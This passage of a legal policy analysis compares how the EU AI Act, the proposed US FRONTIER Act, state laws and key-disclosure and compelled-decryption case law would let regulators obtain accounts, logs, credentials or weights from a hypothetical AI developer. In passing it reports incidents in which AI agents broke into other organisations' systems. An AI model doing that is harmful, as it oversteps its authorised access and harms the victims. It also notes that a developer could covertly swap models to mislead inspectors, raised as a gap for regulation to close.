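### Refusals, experts and procedural rights

The company must provide access, acting through the people who legally represent it. If it refuses, Article 92 does not let officials enter its offices or seize its servers. They would have to rely on fines, or on the Commission's separate power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In September 2026, when a journalist asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

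Article 101 caps fines at 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines apply to developers that intentionally or negligently refuse access, ignore an information request or answer one misleadingly. With a turnover of €20 billion, Larkfield would risk a fine of up to €600 million. The implementing regulation mentions time limits for periodic penalty payments, which usually grow until the company complies, but Article 101 provides only for fines.

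The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. In judging their independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources they share with a developer, their earlier work for the Commission, and their contracts with any developer over at least the previous twelve months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. A strict ban would exclude many of the people who know most about testing frontier models, because they learned how to do it by working with the developers.

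Experts must declare their interests and keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them. Larkfield could object that an expert was not independent, but it could not veto the appointment.

Most of the developer's procedural rights concern fines. Before imposing one, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can see the documents the findings mention, with other people's business secrets removed. A few named outside lawyers and experts can normally see unredacted documents in the file, though not the Commission's internal ones. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts that period, generally up to ten years in total.

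A developer has fewer rights before it has to provide access. It could ask the EU's courts to annul the decision, but bringing a case does not automatically suspend it. Larkfield would need to persuade a judge to suspend the decision before the deadline. The hotel owners in *Patel* similarly complained that they had no opportunity for review before they had to comply.

Articles 91, 92 and 101 and the implementing regulation do not mention self-incrimination. Larkfield could still rely on the protection in *Orkem*, because the Court of Justice derived it from companies' general rights of defence rather than from a statute's wording. But *Orkem* would not excuse Larkfield from opening an account for an evaluator, because doing so would not be an admission of infringement.

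Larkfield's employees have less certain protection. If an evaluator asked an engineer to explain how she ran the safety tests, the regulation does not specify whether she could decline or how the authorities could use her answer. The Commission can fine only the model's provider, Larkfield, so to use the stronger protection in *DB v Consob*, she would have to point to some other danger, such as a national prosecution for fraud.

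### Models that nobody outside the company can buy

Larkfield's best argument against demand 2 is that the Act may not cover the internal model. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before a company places them on the market. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), describes this as a structural gap, because the models that caused the summer's incidents were in internal testing. According to the commentary, lawmakers wrote the Act with finished products in mind.

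The Act's preamble narrows the gap somewhat. It says the obligations should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and the use does not affect people's rights. By implication, they may apply if the internal use is essential to the product. The Commission would have a reasonable case if the deployed model's safety filter depended on Larkfield's internal model, and a weaker one if staff only used the internal model to summarise meetings.

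If the internal model falls within the Act, the implementing regulation describes demand 2 almost exactly. Demand 1, for an account on the deployed model, is even easier to justify once the Commission has grounds for an evaluation.

For demand 3, Article 91 should be enough to get readable logs if they are necessary for checking compliance. An audit key is arguably "information" too, but the Commission would struggle to show that it needed the key once Larkfield had delivered the logs in full. Larkfield could raise the same objection about scope, though, because the logs record tests of the internal model.

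Demand 4 is more doubtful. The Commission can require access to the hosting infrastructure, but Larkfield can provide that without handing over its master credential. No single employee can use the credential, so the rule about employees' access does not help the Commission much. Demand 5 would depend on whether access to the weights includes getting a copy.

### The Commission's first requests

The Commission has started by requesting information from AI developers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*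 reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Huxiu reports more than thirty recipients.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, describes requests to both companies about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. If the companies' formal answers are also insufficient, the AI Office could move on to Article 92. The Commission does not appear to have issued any access decision by early December 2026, so the provisions on weights, hosting infrastructure and logging are still untested.

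### Auditors instead of officials in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a US House bill, would send auditors into AI companies and have officials rely largely on their findings. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other sponsors. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license some of the auditors and receive reports.

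The duties depend on the developer's size. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. It counts as large if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The thresholds for a very large developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

Every large developer would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and pay an outside auditor to check each year whether the developer followed it. The developer and the auditor could not have a financial stake in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result.

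A very large developer would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", or verifier, to judge whether its framework and safeguards were adequate. Even if the annual auditor found that Larkfield had run every test it promised, the verifier could find that it had promised the wrong ones. The verifier would report at least every six months. Its work would include risks from models that the company used only internally, which avoids the doubt over whether the EU's law covers unreleased models.

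Both kinds of auditor would be entitled to the "materials, records, personnel, systems, and all other information" reasonably necessary for their work. That is broad enough to cover an account on either of Larkfield's models, decrypted test logs and interviews with engineers. It could also cover examining the weights if the assessment required it. The bill does not mention credentials, however, so Larkfield could choose how to give auditors access to its systems and could keep its keys.

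Larkfield could also impose security rules that make the annual auditor read everything on its premises and forbid the auditor to take notes or to copy, keep or remove materials. Its security rules for the verifier would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The verifier would also have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. The bill does not expressly require the annual auditor to do that, though the auditor's report must explain what information it reviewed. A company could therefore hinder the annual audit more easily than the verifier's inspection.

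### What the American government could get from the auditors

The Under Secretary would have fuller access to the annual audit than the Attorney General. Both could request the auditor's report with the developer's redactions. But a separate clause requires developers to send the Under Secretary, and not the Attorney General, an unredacted copy of anything they redact for publication, which would include the audit report.

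Both officials could also ask Larkfield or the verifier for the unredacted report and its "supporting materials", which Larkfield and the verifier must keep for at least five years. The bill does not define "supporting materials", but the safety-test logs should count if the verifier based a finding on them. A ban on copying the logs would not keep them from the government, because Larkfield itself would have to provide them. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to reproduce a finding.

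This gives officials an indirect route to demand 3 but not to a model credential. Under these provisions, they could not query either model themselves and would have to ask a verifier to do it. This protects Larkfield's secrets better than the European arrangement, but it relies on the competence and independence of a firm that Larkfield chooses and pays. The licensing rules are meant to address that reliance, and they would require the Under Secretary to revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence.

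The bill might let the Attorney General obtain notes of an engineer's interview with the verifier, since they could count as supporting materials. Like the EU's rules, the bill does not mention self-incrimination or limit how her statements could be used. An engineer who feared prosecution would need legal advice before the interview.

Using private auditors might not avoid the Fourth Amendment either. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railway companies as government searches because federal regulations required some of the tests and strongly encouraged others. A developer could make a similar argument about a verifier with a federal licence and a statutory right to enter. The argument is weaker than one against a search by government officials, because the developer picks the verifier and sets reasonable conditions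 for its visits.

A developer that denied an auditor or verifier access would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. Even at the maximum penalty, a refusal would have to last about 600 days to cost $600 million, while Larkfield risked €600 million under the EU law. Injunctions would probably matter more, because a company that disobeyed one would be in contempt of court.

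The bill's daily penalty applies to a list of verification duties. The list includes access for the verifier but omits the government's right to the unredacted report and supporting materials, though the Attorney General could still seek an injunction to obtain them. The omission looks like a drafting mistake, since the list does include a subsection about state attorneys general that places no duty on developers.

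The heaviest penalties are for disobeying an emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years. An emergency order would not let officials inspect a model, but a verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, so its inspections could lead to an order.

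### The bill's prospects and its rivals

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and the House does not appear to have passed it since. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced.

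Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counts dozens of bills across the two chambers to regulate AI or promote its growth. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would give officials the most access. It would have the Energy Department test the most advanced models and would require developers to supply code, training data and weights on request. Refusal would cost at least $1 million a day. Of the American proposals described here, it is the only one that plainly supports demand 5.

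The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the draft bill Anthropic circulated, by contrast, would not require evaluators to have a licence, and that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Without licensing, the government would have less control over who inspected AI systems, and it could not remove a lax evaluator by revoking its licence.

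### California and New York

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. It specifically covers state rules that make developers give auditors access to models, weights or source code. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

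California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and regularly send that office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Officials would therefore learn something about Larkfield's internal model from Larkfield's own summaries, but the law does not give them a user account, the test logs or any key.

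SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A California attorney general who suspected that Larkfield had lied about its safety tests could issue an ordinary investigative subpoena for the logs. Each violation of the law carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect at the start of 2027, was amended to follow California's law closely. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million. Like California's law, it gives officials information about models but no right to log in to them.

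### Federal access without a statute

The federal government has gained access to models without new legislation from Congress. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

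On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare article describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

Export controls restrict who may receive a technology but do not require its owner to let inspectors examine it. Still, a developer that has seen the government take a rival's models off the market has a strong reason to volunteer access to its own. Larkfield could therefore find demand 1 or 2 hard to refuse even though no statute supported either, and it would have few rules to rely on if officials asked for too much. The public cannot easily check how the framework operates, because the administration was refusing to release information about it in November, according to The Information's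 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

The government has also pressed companies to hire auditors. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that, on 3 December 2026, the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and engage outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know the standards. The commitments are voluntary, so an auditor whose client withheld test logs could complain or resign but could not rely on the FRONTIER Act's daily penalties.

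### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested many leading models by agreement with their developers. In 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised a law to make those agreements binding, but Parliament does not appear to have passed one. Without statutory functions, the institute also could not rely on the ground best suited to a safety regulator for a section 49 notice.

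Another British regulator already has something close to supervised access. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can require some online services, mainly search engines and services where users share content, to let it watch remotely as their algorithms operate and to run tests while it watches. Ofcom can use this power only for its online safety work, and the power would apply to Larkfield only if the deployed model were part of a covered service. Parliament could extend a similar power to cover AI developers without letting officials hold any credential.

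The table compares how much a regulator could obtain from Larkfield under each arrangement, assuming Larkfield is a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act.

| Demand | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (bill) | California and New York | US federal framework and British institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Account on the deployed model | Yes, with grounds for an evaluation | Auditors only | No special right | By agreement |
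| 2. Employee's access to the internal model | Yes, if the Act covers the model | Auditors only, under Larkfield's security rules | No, but officials get reports on internal risks | By agreement |
| 3. Key to the safety-test logs | Readable logs likely; the key itself doubtful | Auditors can read the logs; officials can request supporting materials | No, but a subpoena could seek readable logs | By agreement |
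| 4. Master credential | Access to hosting infrastructure possible; the credential doubtful | No; Larkfield decides how to open its systems | No | No legal basis |
| 5. Copy of the weights | Access possible; a copy uncertain | Auditors may be able to examine them; Larkfield can forbid copying | No | No legal basis |

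## Who must prove what, and how strongly

The European Commission can demand access to a model without proving that the developer broke any rule, but it must prove a refusal before it can fine the developer for it. Lawyers may use the term "burden of proof" for both. A dispute over Larkfield's audit key could depend on four separate points: whether the authority had good enough grounds for the demand, whether the recipient can comply, whether a claim of privilege fails, and whether anyone has refused in a way the law punishes. Different sides may have to prove these points, and to different standards.

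The weakest of the usual standards is reasonable grounds, which a mistaken belief can satisfy. Civil courts normally accept a fact if it is more likely true than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities or, in the United States, a preponderance of the evidence. American courts sometimes require clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard. Criminal courts in Britain, Australia and the United States convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. French judges follow their *intime conviction* (inner conviction) and must acquit if they still have a doubt.

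Judges seldom put numbers on standards of proof. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein asked his colleagues on a New York federal court to do so. Their answers ranged from 60% to 75% for clear and convincing evidence, and from 76% to 95% for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

| Law | Grounds for the demand | Ability to comply | What defeats a claim of privilege | What proves a punishable refusal |
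|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Part III | Reasonable grounds to believe that the person has the key and that the other conditions hold | Courts presume it if prosecutors prove earlier possession; prosecutors must disprove a properly raised claim of loss | The interference is proportionate | Proof beyond reasonable doubt |
| France, Article 434-15-2 | Investigators suspect a link between the encryption and an offence | Prosecutors must prove that the accused knows the key | The data exists independently of the accused's will | The court's inner conviction; doubt favours the accused |
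| Australia, section 3LA | Reasonable grounds to suspect that the device holds or gives access to evidence | The magistrate must be satisfied that the person has relevant knowledge; prosecutors must later prove ability | Companies have none; for individuals, the statute must have removed it | Proof beyond reasonable doubt |
| United States | Relevance for a subpoena; probable cause for a criminal search warrant | In civil contempt, the person must produce evidence of inability | The government proves that the act would tell it nothing new; courts disagree on the standard | Clear and convincing evidence for civil contempt; proof beyond reasonable doubt for criminal contempt |
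| EU AI Act | Documents are insufficient, or the Commission is investigating systemic risk | The Act sets no separate test | Companies can refuse only to admit an infringement | The Commission must prove an intentional or negligent refusal |

Only the United States regularly makes the privilege depend on proving what a particular person knows. The other systems mostly leave that argument for the trial of someone who has refused.

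### Section 53 and the missing key

Under section 53 of Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act, prosecutors must prove that the accused knowingly failed to comply with a section 49 notice. The section also deals with the most obvious excuse, that she no longer has the key. If prosecutors prove she had it at any time before she received the notice, the court presumes she still had it afterwards.

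She can challenge this presumption by offering enough evidence to raise a genuine issue about whether she had the key between receiving the notice and the deadline. She does not have to persuade the court that her account is true. Once she raises the issue, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that she had the key.

Suppose prosecutors show that a Larkfield engineer decrypted the test logs in March and received a notice in June. If she offers no evidence about the time in between, the March decryption is enough to establish possession of the key. If she testifies that she deleted her only copy in April and produces a record of the deletion, prosecutors have to disprove her account, which they might do by finding a backup.

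A claim that she forgot a passphrase is harder to judge, because the only direct evidence may be her own word. Her testimony might raise the issue, but a jury could easily disbelieve it if she had typed the passphrase every week until the notice arrived.

The wording sets no time limit on the presumption, so it applies equally to a key someone last used five years ago and one she used yesterday, although the longer gap would make her evidence of losing the key more believable. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in *Salabiaku v. France* (1988) that criminal law may contain presumptions against the accused, within reasonable limits that preserve the rights of the defence. Section 53 probably stays within those limits because the accused needs so little evidence to shift the burden back to the prosecution.

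Someone who complies late has a defence if she shows that she could not reasonably have met the deadline and that she made the disclosure as soon as she reasonably could. The Act does not provide that raising the issue is enough for this defence, so she may have to prove it on the balance of probabilities.

The French and Australian offences contain no presumption that a person who once had a key still has it. French prosecutors must prove that the accused knew the key, though they can rely on circumstances such as regular use of the device. In Australia, being "capable of complying" is part of the section 3LA offence, so prosecutors must prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

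A company that receives a compulsory notice under Australia's 2018 Act has to comply only as far as it is capable. But the penalty is civil, so the government needs to prove a breach only on the balance of probabilities. The company has a defence if it proves that complying would have required it to do something abroad that foreign law forbids. This defence could matter to Larkfield if its logs were on servers in Europe.

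### Proving that a person knows a passcode

An American court may have to decide what a person knows before ordering her to act. To claim the Fifth Amendment privilege, she must first show reasonable grounds to fear that complying could incriminate her, which is usually easy. The government can then overcome the privilege by proving that whatever she would communicate by complying is a foregone conclusion.

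Courts agree that the government bears the burden of proof but disagree on how strong that proof must be, as Orin Kerr explains in *Compelled Decryption and the Privilege Against Self-Incrimination*. The reasonable particularity test comes from disputes over documents and helps little when the only question is whether someone knows a passcode.

Two federal trial judges chose different standards of proof for the foregone conclusion rule. In *United States v. Fricosu* (2012), a judge in Colorado applied the preponderance of the evidence standard. Kerr notes that the judge did not explain this choice or cite any authority for it. In *United States v. Spencer* (2018), Judge Charles Breyer of California required clear and convincing evidence. He reasoned that the rule is an exception to an important constitutional protection, so the government should have to meet a high standard to use it.

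The evidence against Spencer was strong. Techdirt's *Another Federal Court Says Compelled Decryption Doesn't Raise Fifth Amendment Issues* quotes Judge Breyer's summary of it. Investigators found a phone, a laptop and an external hard drive in Spencer's home. He admitted owning the phone and laptop and supplied their login passwords. He also admitted buying and encrypting a hard drive that matched the description of the one in his home. Breyer let the government make him decrypt all three devices but, in line with Kerr's view, barred it from directly using the fact that he had done so.

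In *Commonwealth v. Jones* (2019), the highest court of Massachusetts went further and required proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Police had taken a phone from Jones's pocket. He had earlier given them its number as his own, and a witness described communicating with him on it. The court found that this evidence met that standard.

The court gave two main reasons for setting the standard so high. A fact is hardly a foregone conclusion if the government is not certain of it, and a lower standard would put more people at risk of being held in contempt for failing to enter passcodes they did not know. The court based the standard on the Massachusetts constitution, so federal judges do not have to follow it, even in Massachusetts.

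The second reason is the stronger one. Imagine 100 people, each 90% likely to know the passcode to their device. If the estimates are accurate, about ten of them do not know it. A judge who treated 90% as clear and convincing evidence would order all 100 to unlock their devices, including the ten who could not. Requiring more certainty would spare those ten, but it would also leave about 90 devices locked that their users could open.

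The choice matters less if the ten have a good chance to explain themselves later. But someone who never knew a passcode may have no way to prove it, and a judge who has already found otherwise will be hard to persuade.

### Inability in civil contempt

Civil contempt is meant to make people obey, so a court should not jail someone for disobeying an order she cannot obey. But in American courts she has to produce some evidence that she cannot comply.

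The leading case is *United States v. Rylander* (1983). The Internal Revenue Service wanted the records of companies that Rylander ran, and a court ordered him to produce them. He swore in writing that he did not have them, then invoked the Fifth Amendment when the government tried to question him about it. The Supreme Court held that claiming the privilege is not a substitute for evidence. It also held that he could not reopen the earlier finding that he had the records at the contempt hearing, although he could still show that he was now unable to produce them.

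A Larkfield engineer who says she has forgotten the passphrase may have to answer questions about when she last used it and what she was doing at the time. If she refuses to answer, the judge may conclude that nothing supports her claim.

In *United States v. Apple MacPro Computer*, Francis Rawls, a former Philadelphia police officer, said that he could not remember the passwords to two encrypted hard drives. The judge found that he did remember them, after hearing evidence that Rawls's sister had seen him unlock his computer with the drives attached. Rawls spent more than four years in jail. In 2020 the Third Circuit ordered his release because a federal statute limits the confinement of an uncooperative witness to 18 months. True and false claims of forgetting are hard to tell apart, so the limit protects people whom a judge has wrongly disbelieved.

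English courts demand more from the side alleging contempt. In *Re Bramblevale* (1970), a company's liquidator wanted its account books from a former director. The director claimed that petrol had soaked them in a car accident and that he had thrown them away. The trial judge did not believe him and jailed him. The Court of Appeal released him, reasoning that a lie about the books did not prove beyond reasonable doubt that he still had them.

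American courts are less sympathetic to people who arrange their own inability to comply. In *FTC v. Affordable Media* (1999), a couple accused of running a fraudulent investment scheme had put their money in a trust in the Cook Islands. When a judge ordered them to bring it back, the terms of the trust removed them as trustees, and the remaining trustee refused to send the money. The judge held the couple in contempt, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the finding because they had not shown that they had lost control of the trust. It thought people who set up such trusts should face an especially heavy burden of proving that they cannot comply, since their attempts to do so may be a charade.

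Larkfield has a legitimate reason to divide its master credential, because doing so prevents any one thief or dishonest employee from using it. Larkfield would look more like the couple in that case if it gave the five shares to employees in five countries and told them to refuse all government requests.

### An engineer who probably holds a share

Suppose access logs make it 90% likely that a particular engineer holds one of the five shares. Suppose also that prosecutors have logs of the same quality for four other engineers, and that errors about different engineers are independent. Take 75% as the threshold for clear and convincing evidence and 95% for proof beyond reasonable doubt. All figures in this example are illustrative.

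The chance that three engineers named in an order all hold shares is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The chance that at least three of the five hold shares is about 99%, the sum of the chances that exactly three do (7.3%), exactly four do (32.8%) and all five do (59.0%).

| Standard and illustrative threshold | One engineer holds a share: 90% | Three named engineers all hold shares: 73% | At least three of the five hold shares: 99% |
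|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities: above 50% | Met | Met | Met |
| Clear and convincing evidence: 75% | Met | Not met | Met |
| Beyond reasonable doubt: 95% | Not met | Not met | Met |

In most systems, 90% is enough to justify a demand on the engineer. A British authority would have reasonable grounds to believe that she had the share, and an Australian magistrate could probably be satisfied that she had relevant knowledge. Each demand would still have to meet its other conditions.

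If her share were a memorised passphrase and she claimed the privilege in an American court, she would lose under *Fricosu* or *Spencer* but could refuse under *Jones*, although some judges in Weinstein's survey would have treated 90% as proof beyond reasonable doubt. To convict her in Britain of withholding the share, prosecutors would need better evidence that she had ever held it. The presumption in section 53 would not help them, because it applies only after they have proved earlier possession.

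Even if it were certain that she held a share, that would not show she could open the system. If an order told her to "unlock the hosting system," she could not comply alone, and she could easily prove this from Larkfield's design. The order should tell her only to enter her share. Entering it would satisfy the order, even if every other holder refused.

For the company, it hardly matters who holds the shares, because Larkfield handed them out and should know who has them. A record showing that three people used the master credential last week would be better evidence that Larkfield can comply than any calculation about named engineers. The 99% figure also depends on the logs being independent. If one faulty login system produced all of them, the figure could be as low as 90%.

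Larkfield has no privilege in the United States, so the standards in *Spencer* and *Jones* would not help it. It would have to obey a valid order or show why it could not. If three of the five holders refused, nobody could use the credential, and Larkfield would have to show that it had made all reasonable efforts to comply. A judge would probably want to know whether Larkfield had ordered the holders to cooperate, looked for a recovery method and tried to transfer their shares to other staff.

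### Inspecting a model and stopping it

Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would need more justification to stop a model than to get information about it. The Under Secretary would not have to prove anything to order an extra assessment or see a verifier's supporting materials, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The text published by the US House of Representatives lets the Secretary start with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary must let the developer respond and fix the problem, unless the risk is too imminent. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, which the Secretary must hold and decide within 30 days. At the hearing, the Secretary must disclose the information behind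 the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.

The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order, but that burden may be fairly light. The bill does not define "adequate evidence." Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for information that supports a reasonable belief, which is closer to reasonable grounds than to a balance of probabilities. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, also decides whether the Secretary has met that burden.

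Judges could hear constitutional claims against a provisional order, but they could not otherwise review it until the Secretary had replaced it with a final order, which would last 90 days and be renewable. They could then set the final order aside only if the developer persuaded them that it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could block an AI model only by persuading a federal court to order it, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft follows from Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which argues that governments should have legal authority to block dangerous deployments. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the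 department or to independent evaluators. It would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model running.

The bills differ mainly over whether the model keeps running while the two sides argue, and over who has to convince the judge. They differ less over the size of the feared harm. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) gives the draft's thresholds as death or injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures in its definition of catastrophic risk.

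Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft by comparing it with emergency powers over workplace and chemical dangers. He argued that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse, but accepted that the standard for using it must not be impossible to meet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so the government should stop the model first and argue afterwards. He points out that even under workplace safety law, a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer.

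The disagreement is partly about whether the government must prove that a risk exists or that the disaster will probably happen. Suppose Larkfield earns €20 billion a year from its deployed model, so a 45-day halt would cost it about €2.5 billion in revenue. If the halt would prevent a €100 billion disaster, it would be worth that cost even if the disaster were only 2.5% likely. But a judge who asked whether the disaster was more likely than not would let the model run. Both bills refer to a foreseeable risk, and the FRONTIER Act adds that it must be material, but a statute could say more clearly how likely the harm has to be.

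### Whether access should need less proof

The best reason to require less proof for access is that officials need access to get the proof. Larkfield has the test logs, the internal model and the staff who understand them. If the Commerce Department had to show that the internal model was dangerous before it could see the logs, it would usually fail, even if the model was dangerous. Mowshowitz makes a related point about Anthropic's draft, under which the government might see inside the company only through an evaluator the developer chose. With such a limited view, officials would find it harder to meet a high standard in court.

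Access also usually does less harm than a shutdown. Inspectors who spend a week reading logs in Larkfield's offices take up staff time and learn some secrets, but customers keep their service. American law already requires less proof for access than for closure in other industries, since a subpoena needs only relevance while an order to close a business normally needs a finding of danger or wrongdoing.

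The first argument for requiring more proof is the risk of harassment. A government that needs hardly any reason to inspect can single out a company it dislikes, repeat its demands and pass what it finds to prosecutors. The export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026 gave developers reason to worry about this, and Hashim sees the draft bill as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious executive branch. A low standard for access also weakens a high standard for restriction if officials can threaten endless inspections until the developer gives in.

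Some kinds of access can also do more lasting damage than a temporary halt. Under the FRONTIER Act, a mistaken emergency order would lapse unless the Secretary renewed it, and Larkfield could then resume business. But if a thief stole the regulator's copy of the weights or copied anything with the master credential, Larkfield could not undo the loss.

The amount of proof a regulator needs should therefore depend on the harm its demand could do, and the word "access" should not by itself justify a low standard. To get an account on the deployed model or readable logs, the regulator should only have to show that they are relevant to its inquiry. Supervised access to the internal model needs limits on scope and duration, but should not require evidence that Larkfield did anything wrong. To get the master credential or a copy of the weights, the regulator should have to prove to a judge, by clear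 and convincing evidence, that supervised access would not answer its question.

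## Legal designs for compelled access to AI systems

A statute that required more proof for access that could do more harm would have to distinguish between forms of access, and key disclosure laws make few such distinctions. Applying them to AI also assumes that a model credential is a kind of key, that a regulated developer is in the same position as a suspect, and that continuing access is like a single disclosure. Each assumption is true of only some of the demands on Larkfield.

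### A model credential as a key

Under the older laws, a credential that opens stored files may count as a key, but a login that only allows queries probably does not.

Keys and credentials also differ in who keeps control after they are handed over. Once police have a seized disk and the right key, the suspect cannot change what they will find. A credential works only while Larkfield's servers accept it, and Larkfield could narrow it, cancel it or quietly connect it to another model. Police notice a wrong decryption key at once because it normally produces gibberish, but a substitute model would produce fluent answers, so inspectors might not notice the switch. Unlike a key disclosure law, a statute on model access therefore needs to require the developer to keep the model, its instructions and its filters unchanged during an inspection.

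A credential is safer to hand over than an audit key because Larkfield keeps control of it. Larkfield could cancel the regulator's account within minutes if a thief stole it, but replacing a stolen audit key would not protect any encrypted logs the thief had already copied.

### A developer as a suspect

The comparison with a suspect holds when prosecutors suspect Larkfield of fraud or an engineer of deleting failed tests. It also holds in Europe when a regulator threatens a fine heavy enough to count as criminal. It fails for routine supervision, and the difference mostly helps the regulator, because the strongest protections in the passcode cases belong to individuals facing prosecution. A legislature can also tell developers years in advance which records to keep and in what form, which it cannot usefully do for a suspect's phone.

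But suspicion also limits what police do, because they know from the suspected offence and the seized device what to look for and when they have finished. A regulator that suspects nothing has no such limits unless the statute sets them.

### One disclosure and continuing access

Demand 3 is a single disclosure if it covers a fixed set of logs. If the audit key also opens future logs, such as next month's, the regulator gets continuing access that it did not request. Demand 5 is a single act with permanent effects because the regulator would keep its copy of the weights.

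Demand 2 calls for ongoing access. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend that outside evaluators work inside developers continuously because models and safeguards change so quickly. A judge who approves an open-ended account can't weigh a specific intrusion, as with an order for one key, because the account allows searches that nobody has thought of yet. The approval should therefore expire.

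Inspection law is the better precedent for compelled access to AI systems. Charnock and colleagues point to nuclear power, banking and meat production, where inspectors already work on site. The American nuclear rule they cite gives resident inspectors immediate access equivalent to that of regular plant employees, and generally forbids staff to announce that an inspector has arrived. Employee-level access is therefore already established in law, although an inspector with that access to an AI system could copy the model, a risk that does not arise with a reactor.

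### Six designs compared

| Design | Who must comply | What they provide | Strongest US objection | Britain, France, Australia and the EU | Demands it can meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal key disclosure order | Whoever has the key, including employees | The key or readable data | Fifth Amendment, for individuals | Britain: widely available; France: criminal investigations only; Australia: police with a warrant; EU: left to member states | 3; possibly 5 in Australia |
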